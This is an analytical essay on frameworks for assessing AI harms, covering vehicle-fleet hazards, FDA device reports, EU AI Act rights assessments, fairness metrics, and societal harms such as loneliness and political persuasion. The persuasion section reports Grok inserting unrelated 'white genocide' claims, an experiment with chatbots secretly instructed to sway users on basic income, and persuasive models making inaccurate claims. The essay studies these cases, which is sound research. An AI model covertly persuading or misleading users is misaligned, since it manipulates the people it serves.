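Engineers applying ISO 26262 rate hazards one vehicle at a time, which can also miss the danger of many cars failing at once. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a power outage. One stopped car is a nuisance, but dozens could block the routes that fire engines use. Other effects involve no hazard to anyone in particular. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger.

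| Event | In a count of injury crashes? | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A car and a cyclist collide, injuring the cyclist | Yes, whoever was at fault | Crash reports |
| Cars enter a construction closure and hit nobody | No | Recall reports, road workers' complaints |
| A car tries to pass a police traffic break | No | Police reports, video |
| A car delays an ambulance | No, even if the patient dies | Fire department and dispatch logs |
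| Cars block intersections in a power outage | Only if someone crashes and is hurt | City traffic records |
| Empty cars add to traffic | No | Mileage data |

Every event in the table except the empty miles could injure someone, so Guide 51's definition of harm covers it. The crash count omits most of these events because it includes only collisions. An assessor could include them without changing the taxonomy by counting hazardous states as well as injuries. California's regulator did something similar when it acted on near misses. It requires Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the freeways.

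### Adverse-event reports for medical AI

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Each report falls into one of three categories: death, injury or malfunction. A malfunction is reportable only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports from 2010 to 2023. Its data set covers 823 AI devices and 943 reports, and most of the reports are about two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. The reports comprise 857 malfunctions (91 per cent), 84 injuries and two deaths. For devices without AI, malfunctions make up 77 per cent of reports.

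Even the category of death, which should be the clearest, was unreliable. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and both reports indicate that the device was not to blame. In another case, a hospital patient received a negative result from a heart-scan analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Malfunction reports can also be hard to interpret. A heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure that could have killed someone.

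Bias against a group is even harder to find in such a database. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked properly, since it also implied a 20 per cent chance of that result. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it, and a report about a single patient would not show this.

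Reports about the triage assistant could even be misleading. Suppose staff report all 60 patients whose urgency it underrates in a year and record each patient's ethnicity. The database would contain 15 reports about the group with the higher error rate and 45 about everyone else, which would look like a problem mainly for the majority. To see the disparity, an assessor would also need the number of urgent patients in each group. MAUDE has no denominator of this kind because it does not record how often anyone uses a device.

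A slow loss of accuracy is just as hard to spot. It can happen because the patients change, which Babic and colleagues call covariate shift, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes, which they call concept drift. If the triage assistant's error rate rose from 3 to 4 per cent, the hospital would have 80 under-rated patients a year instead of 60. The difference between two such counts varies by about 12 by chance, so even perfect reporting from one hospital would give only weak evidence of the change. The staff might also never report it. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that works so badly that doctors ignore it. The regulator never learns of the problem because nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

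None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not say whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general. Location matters especially for AI because a model trained on one population may do badly on another.

More detailed categories would help only a little. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports using an international scheme with 27 main types of device problem, one of which covers software. The scheme helps separate programming errors from broken parts, but each report still describes an event. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2 per cent of AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8 per cent had been recalled, both lower than the rates for other devices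 cleared by the same route. These lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer or that their typical failures don't generate reports. The same study found that many of the summaries supporting clearance contained no assessment of bias, so unequal error rates could go unnoticed both before and after release.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, along with assessments of performance for different patient groups. They do not blame MAUDE for the gap, since its designers built it for devices such as hip implants. Their proposal would keep physical harm as the concern but measure it across a population instead of patient by patient. A missed heart attack is a physical injury whatever the patient's ethnicity, so an assessor working from a list of physical harms can still find discrimination by comparing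 how often heart attacks are missed in different ethnic groups.

### The case for adding psychological harm only

Other harms would remain off the list even with better data. Fearnley and colleagues propose that safety engineers add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The definition includes passing frustration as well as depression. An assessor would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, so a chatbot would not count as unsafe merely because it frustrated users.

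In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of prompts. A less obvious example is Dora, a voice assistant that conducts telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers warned that if Dora handled all the easy cases, clinicians would see only difficult ones and might burn out faster. There is also a legal precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological, partly in response to evidence about social media.

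Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering, to show that existing methods can handle such harm. The analyst puts an unwanted event, such as abusive output from a chatbot, in the middle. Causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and preventive controls, such as adversarial testing, go between the causes and the event. Consequences, from minor to major psychological harm, go on the right, along with controls that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a user can interact with the chatbot.

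Fearnley and colleagues would leave out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities, institutions or ecosystems. Their main reason is that an engineer would struggle to identify such harm, estimate its probability or decide how much of it is acceptable, because it is often indirect and slow and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system. They also worry that "safety" would lose its meaning. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

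The practical argument for exclusion is strong for harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, since no bow-tie diagram could reliably link a chatbot to an election ten years later. It is much weaker for discrimination, which Fearnley and colleagues also class as systemic. A hospital with good records needs only an afternoon to compare the triage assistant's error rates for two ethnic groups. Measuring the distress the assistant causes would take questionnaires, a comparison group and some judgement about what else was happening in patients' lives. If the test for inclusion is whether current methods can assess a harm, unequal accuracy has a better claim than psychological harm.

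Dobbe's work also challenges the boundary, because it applies system safety directly to discrimination. In predictive policing, Dobbe would extend the analysis beyond the model to the police practices that produce its data and act on its output, so that biased practices appear as part of the hazard. Dobbe treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal similarly. Designers who had modelled how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health could have set a constraint against unjustified accusations and provided a proper route of appeal. This approach doesn't need a probability for each harm, but someone must name a state that the system must never enter. That is feasible for a false accusation but much harder for a gradual loss of trust in public institutions.

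The history of system safety also suggests that the boundary can change. Engineers added environmental damage to their assessments, even though it can be widespread, slow and dependent on politics. Fearnley and colleagues themselves cite that change as a successful precedent for working with specialists from other fields.

Their best reply is that they assign systemic harm to the wider field of ethical AI, where people with different expertise can study it, and that an engineer who signs off on a risk nobody can estimate may give false reassurance. Whether this division of labour protects anyone depends on who can stop a release. If a hospital's safety engineer can block the triage assistant but its ethics committee can only advise, classing unequal accuracy as an ethical problem leaves managers free to use the assistant anyway.

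## Assessments built on fundamental rights

Equal treatment is a right in European law, so unequal accuracy is a legal problem as well as an ethical one. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires some organisations to look for risks to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, education and asylum. Article 9 applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and Article 27 applies to some deployers, which use the systems.

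Both duties cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list covering sensitive areas such as policing, recruitment and emergency triage.

### From the affected people to a remedy

Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and act on them. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), explains that most providers in the listed areas will check their own compliance. If they follow the official technical standards, the law presumes that they comply. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It defines harm to include interference with rights and, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness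 Newsletter* (2026), explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people.

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of Article 27, which requires a separate assessment from the deployer. The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must finish the assessment before first using the system and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator.

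The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a more detailed but non-binding method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Under HUDERIA, the assessor studies the context to see which rights are at stake, consults the people affected, rates the possible impacts, and writes a plan to reduce them. The rating depends on how serious an impact would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is.

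For the triage assistant, an assessor using these methods would work through five steps:

1. People. The assistant affects all emergency patients, but the assessor also looks for groups it may treat differently, such as ethnic minorities or people who describe their symptoms in a second language.
2. Right. The most obvious one is non-discrimination. Data protection matters too, because nurses type in health records.
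3. Interference. The assistant under-rates urgent patients in one ethnic group three times as often as it does other urgent patients.
4. Severity. A delay can kill, which makes it irreversible. But the numbers are small. The assistant under-rates 15 of the group's patients a year, where the lower rate would give five. Once nurses have caught most of the errors, the disparity delays treatment for about one extra patient a year.
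5. Remedy. The hospital can ask the vendor to retrain the model, add a second check by a nurse, tell patients that an AI system helped to rank them, and give them a way to complain.

An engineer who counts injuries might rank one extra delay a year near the bottom of the department's list of hazards, but a rights assessor has reason to act on the threefold error rate even in a year when nobody dies.

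An interference with a right can be lawful, because the law allows limits on most rights if they are justified. FRA (2025) therefore suggests that assessors ask, among other things, whether an interference is necessary and proportionate. A hospital can easily justify recording symptoms in order to treat people, but it would have much more difficulty justifying worse care for one ethnic group. Only a court can decide whether the hospital has violated a right, so the assessor's job is to flag possible interferences.

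Rating severity remains difficult when the harms are so unlike one another. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for researchers on EU-funded projects that uses words instead of numbers. It has four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, and it doesn't average across rights. If the triage assistant had a very high impact on non-discrimination and a low impact on three other rights, an average would make it look fairly harmless. Separate ratings avoid that problem, but they don't help a hospital choose between a version that is more accurate for minorities and one that collects less data about them.

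### Dates, the official template and exemptions

Providers and deployers were due to start these assessments in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 27 covers only the listed areas, so the first compulsory deployer assessments are due in December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

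The template for the Article 27 assessment is not final. The European Commission's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for deployers, and the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft. Organisations that want to start earlier can use unofficial advice. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises researchers on EU-funded projects and includes a section on involving the people affected.

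The July amendments also allow a deployer to paste in relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which many organisations already have to write under privacy law. This avoids duplicated work, but a form already partly filled with privacy analysis may draw attention away from other rights.

Many systems will never get an Article 27 assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure. A private company that ranks job applicants with AI is normally exempt, although the system's provider still has duties under Article 9.

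A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk at all. Article 6(3), known as the filter, exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
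- it performs a preparatory task.

A system that profiles individuals, for example by predicting their behaviour from personal data, cannot use the filter.

The provider makes this judgement itself. FRA found that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The provider of a tool that assesses young children's reading thought the tool performed a narrow procedural task. In asylum cases, a tool that analyses an applicant's speech to check their country of origin might count as performing a preparatory task, but if it misidentifies a dialect, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying.

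The filter is also circular. To know that a system poses no significant risk to rights, a provider must already have done much of the assessment that the filter would exempt it from. People outside the company can check the provider's conclusion only if there is a record. Providers must still document their reasoning, which national authorities can request. They must also register the system in an EU database, though the European Union removed two items from the information required there.

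A deployer can complete the assessment and still use a harmful system. The result is advisory because Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop, and the deployer must notify the regulator but need not wait for approval.

### An algorithm that was accurate about cost

An American health algorithm shows how a system can pass an accuracy test and still treat people unequally. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The product predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients with the highest costs would need the most help. It did not use race as an input.

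The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm worked as designed. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

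This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicted spending correctly therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

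An assessor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong, even after separating the results by race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they asked whether people in equal need received equal help, which required a measure of need that did not depend on spending.

### Two definitions of equal treatment

Even when assessors can measure the outcome well, they can disagree about what equal treatment means. Suppose a prison service uses an AI tool to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and refuses early release to those the tool labels high-risk. One definition of fairness is that the label should be equally reliable for every ethnic group. Another is that prisoners who would not reoffend should be equally likely to avoid the label, whatever their ethnic group.

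Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that shows why these definitions conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms are all proportions within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of prisoners labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
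- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

The identity follows from counting. The reoffenders whom the tool correctly labels make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly labelled non-reoffenders as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of all non-reoffenders.

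Suppose groups A and B both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. For 1,000 prisoners in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 325 | 195 |
| All prisoners labelled high-risk | 542 | 325 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 217 | 130 |
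| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The tool passes the first test because a high-risk label is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. It fails the second because a prisoner in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to lose early release as a similar prisoner in group B.

Correcting this would create a different inequality. If the prison service cut group A's false positive rate to 19 per cent without missing more reoffenders, a high-risk label would be right 78 per cent of the time in group A but still only 60 per cent in group B. When the groups have equal false negative rates, a tool can meet both definitions only if the base rates are also equal or it never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

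In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5 per cent of White defendants. The developer replied that the labels were about equally reliable for both groups.

An assessor cannot tell from the right to non-discrimination alone which definition of fairness to use. There is a good case for giving the false positive rate more weight here, since the interference falls on people who lose their liberty because of a mistake. But a parole board that has to act on a label could reasonably care more about how reliable the label is. The base rates also need scrutiny, because they usually come from arrest records, which, like the referrals in Allegheny County, partly reflect whom officials choose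 to watch.

### What organisations assess in practice

Few organisations seem to reach the stage of choosing between definitions. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA conducted 38 interviews about AI in five high-risk areas in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered 11 providers, 10 deployers, five organisations that were both, and 12 experts, including academics and people from human rights bodies.

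None of the providers or deployers had a structured way of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Awareness of discrimination had improved since a similar FRA study in 2020, and some also checked for bias, but mostly informally. One deployer in recruitment had measured bias by gender and age but made no changes as a result.

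People rarely mentioned the rights most closely connected with their own field.

| Area | Interviews | Example of a system | Relevant right that nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Analyses speech to check an applicant's origin | Liberty |
| Education | 6 | Assesses young children's reading | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Ranks job applicants | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
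| Law enforcement | 6 | Estimates whether a complaint to the police is false | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Helps to classify the health of people claiming social insurance | Social security and social assistance |

The gaps in the table may partly reflect vocabulary. Several people in education recognised that a tool could misjudge a child's reading. One deployer had noticed that the tool might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and had asked the provider to change the texts. This is a concern about education even if nobody uses the word "right". In public benefits, one provider mentioned that people might lose income.

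But naming a right can lead people to ask further questions. Besides asking how often the tool misjudges a child, which is a question about accuracy, someone who thinks about the right to education will ask whether the school uses the score to decide what the child learns next, and how long a wrong score stays on file. The experiments on fault trees and medical diagnoses also support naming each right, because people tend to neglect whatever a list leaves unnamed.

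This matters for the design of the official template. FRA recommends that guidance should always cover privacy and data protection, non-discrimination, and access to a remedy, and that accompanying guidance for each field should set out other rights. If those other rights appear only in a separate document, many deployers will probably overlook them. One organisation that FRA interviewed instead starts with questions about 50 rights and uses a description of the system to rule out the irrelevant ones.

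In two interviews about a tool that assesses prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, the deployer said that two audits had found no bias in the variables the tool used, while an expert said that it seemed to assign systematically higher risk to Roma prisoners. Both statements could be true, because an audit that examines each input may miss a disparity in the final scores, and a tool can be equally reliable for two groups while producing very different false positive rates. FRA kept the systems anonymous, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

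Checking for such disparities requires data on ethnicity, which organisations often don't have and may hesitate to collect. One recruitment provider used nationality as a rough substitute. Another organisation called the problem a paradox, because it needed sensitive data to prove that it was not discriminating. The European Union partly addressed this in its July 2026 amendments. Although they don't require deployers to check for bias, they allow them, as well as providers, to process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect bias that could harm people or their rights, and when other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough.

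The remedies were as uneven as the assessments. Many organisations relied on human oversight, although the people overseeing a system may simply accept what it suggests. Some affected people did not know an AI system was involved. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, and one in Spain asked how anyone could complain about a system they had never heard of. An asylum applicant who doesn't know that software chose the background information on their country has the same difficulty, even with a lawyer and a formal right of appeal.

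FRA acknowledges that its sample was small and not representative. Coverage of law enforcement was especially limited, with one provider and two deployers. FRA did not compare countries because each contributed different kinds of system. It also had trouble finding participants. Organisations that agreed to take part may have been more interested in rights than those that refused, in which case awareness could be lower than FRA found.

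The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before any official guidance existed, and FRA (2025) notes that it finished the report before the Commission proposed its amendments. The results therefore show how organisations behaved without a legal requirement. They are weak evidence about what will happen after December 2027, when deployers will have a form to complete and submit to a regulator.

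### Harms without an identifiable rights holder

An assessment of this kind depends on identifying a person whose right is at stake. When clinicians lose skill nationwide, it is hard to say which patient's right the triage assistant has interfered with. Each hospital's Article 27 assessment covers only the people affected by that hospital's use of the assistant, and no hospital is responsible for adding up the effects across hospitals.

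Small interferences with many people raise a similar difficulty. FRA suggests that people applying for benefits might express themselves less freely if an AI system assesses their applications. An assessor would probably rate the effect as minor if one applicant left out a complaint about the agency, but if a million did so, the government would lose an important source of information about its own failures. HUDERIA is better suited to such cases than Article 27 because it also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law, though the assessor still has to find a way to measure those effects.

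Dangerous capabilities are even harder to detect, because they can exist before anyone is affected. An Article 27 assessment starts with the hospital's intended use of the triage assistant and the groups of people likely to be affected by it. A pathogen designed with the assistant's help could kill anybody, so there is no particular group to name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also still excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research, however capable they are. The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models under separate rules on systemic risk.

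Defenders of the rights-based approach can reply that everyone has a right to life, including people whom no assessor can name in advance. European case law gives this some support. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people in the slum beside it. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities had violated the right to life by failing to act.

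In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the same court also accepted a claim about a very diffuse harm, ruling that Switzerland's weak climate policy violated the right to private and family life. The successful claimant was an association of older women. The court rejected the claims of four individual members because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and severely enough. An organisation may therefore be able to bring a case about a harm that is too thinly spread for any one victim to prove. The right to security is less useful for a harm such as a pandemic, because courts have mostly treated it as protection against arbitrary detention.

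These cases make it plausible that a government which ignored a known danger from AI would violate people's rights. They are less helpful to an assessor who has not yet found the danger. In the Turkish case, experts who understood methane had already warned the authorities. A hospital official who reached "right to life" on a list of rights would probably think of missed diagnoses. Someone who knows biology would have to test the triage assistant to find out whether it could help design a pathogen.

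## Assessments built on harm to society

A harm is societal when it appears in a population, an institution or the environment. It may not be visible in any single output. For example, every urgency rating from the triage assistant could be correct while clinicians across the country lost their skill.

Harm to society covers damage to something people share, such as a trustworthy press, and also harm to individuals when it affects very many people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes both. It treats harm to individuals as societal once it is "sufficiently widespread", but gives no figure for how widespread that is.

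### Three layers and five categories

Much of the vocabulary in this family comes from two papers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context. The capability layer covers the system itself, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers the people who use it. The systemic impact layer covers the wider setting, from a single clinic to a whole economy.

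To assess misinformation, for example, an evaluator could measure how often a chatbot makes false statements, run an experiment to see whether people believe them, and track public trust in the news after the chatbot's release. The results can conflict, since a chatbot that is rarely wrong may mislead more people than one that makes absurd mistakes, because its users have stopped checking its answers. Evaluators can make all three kinds of measurement at once, but few evaluations go beyond the first.

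The layers show an assessor where to look, but not what to look for. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they describe into five categories:

- representational harms, such as stereotyped or demeaning images of a social group
- allocative harms, in which a system unfairly withholds things like jobs, loans or benefits
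- quality-of-service harms, in which a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, such as stalking, loss of privacy and loss of control
- societal harms, which people often feel indirectly and which need not come from any single incident.

The first three overlap heavily with the rights family. The last has five subtypes: harm to information, culture, politics and civic life, the economy, and the environment. Clinicians' loss of skill fits under economic harms, where Shelby and colleagues mention deskilling, but they group it with unemployment as a harm to workers. An assessor who treated it the same way might study nurses' job prospects and never test whether they can still recognise a torn aorta.

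The societal category is also very broad. Shelby and colleagues used 68 codes for societal harms in their analysis of the literature and only 10 for quality-of-service harms, yet each group became one of five categories. The experiments on fault trees suggest that people give too little weight to a branch that combines many causes. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy, including theirs, can divert attention from other harms.

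### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

Researchers usually have to study people over time to measure a harm of this kind. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did so in a randomised trial of ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The team registered its research questions in advance, and participants received $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

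The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. Each day, people discussed a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

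After four weeks, participants were on average very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised very slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. This advantage faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

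The result about time spent with the chatbot is the most worrying, but it is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one person averaged almost 28. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonely first and then used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the average changes.

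Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice, which makes that comparison stronger. However, they adjusted it for time spent, and the voices made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with about 4.4 with text). A company choosing between the two designs needs to know their total effect, including the effect of those extra minutes.

An evaluator who tested only the model would probably have preferred the text version. The researchers' automated classifiers found empathy in 47 per cent of the chatbot's text messages, 43 per cent of its messages in the expressive voice and 29 per cent in the neutral voice. The text version also reminded users most often of the value of human relationships, and it ignored their boundaries in 3 per cent of messages, compared with 14 per cent for the expressive voice. Yet among people who used the chatbot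 for the same amount of time, text users became more dependent on it than either group of voice users. An evaluator could not have learned this, or how often participants saw their friends, from transcripts alone.

### Experiments on persuading voters

Persuasion shows even more clearly how a result can change between layers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. At least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce the least accurate claims.

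Changed opinions do not always change behaviour, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on what people did. In such experiments, however, the researchers arrange the political conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues were unsure how many people would choose to have one outside a survey.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in ordinary use. They were concerned about cases like Grok, a chatbot that in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could do something similar far more subtly.

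The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each participant in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

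Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The average effect of a message on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes their minds:

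average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

Assignment to the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people. A forecaster who knew the exact exposure but assumed the hidden argument was as persuasive as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, would have predicted an average effect of 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. That is about five times the actual result. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one.

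Exposure was low even though Velez and colleagues tried to increase it. They chose a subject connected to everyday worries about work and money, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Four in ten people still never encountered the subject.

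A test of the models alone could not have predicted this. In a separate survey experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Persuasion also depends on the audience. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less able to correct people's economic misconceptions if they believe it is politically biased.

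The small effect is only partly reassuring. Velez and colleagues tested one issue, using deliberately restrained instructions and models not trained to persuade, but they expect even smaller effects on issues where people's views are more fixed. They also found that users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to try hidden persuasion. Still, if 3 million voters in a state used one chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 30,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether a shift of that size is likely, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one.

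Both this experiment and the loneliness trial randomised individuals, so they could miss effects that spread from person to person. Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with a fictional advice chatbot that does well in a six-month test. After its release, whole groups of friends receive the same advice to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress, and they leave their jobs or universities together. The test missed this because it had not recruited groups of friends. Researchers could look for such effects by randomising whole schools or towns, but they would need a large number of schools or towns.

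### Rare disasters, unused capabilities and shared causes

Studies that look for small average changes are badly suited to detecting rare but severe harms. If a chatbot led one user in 50,000 to self-harm, 2,000 people would be affected among 100 million users, but a trial of 981 people would have only a 2 per cent chance of including one of them.

A dangerous capability does not show up in population data until somebody uses it. To cover such capabilities, Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model provides harmful biological information and modelling how a resulting biohazard might spread. Shelby and colleagues mention weapons of war under political harms, but their categories include no heading for a triage assistant that could help design a pathogen.

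It can also be impossible to attribute a societal harm to one system. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars in US stock market value within minutes. Each algorithm might have passed a test on its own. Chatbots are similarly hard to assess individually, because people who avoid one company's product may use another's, leaving researchers without a clean comparison group. If five vendors sell triage assistants, each can reasonably argue that clinicians would have lost their triage skills even without its product.

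### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell tried to include such cases in an exhaustive taxonomy. They assume that AI has led to harm on a societal scale and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators. The questions are whether a unified group had primary responsibility, and whether that group expected the AI to have a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and was acting mainly for a state. The answers divide the risks into six types.

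| Type | The creators | How clinicians could lose their skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No group is primarily accountable | Many vendors' assistants together replace practice |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Expected no major impact | A research prototype spreads to every hospital |
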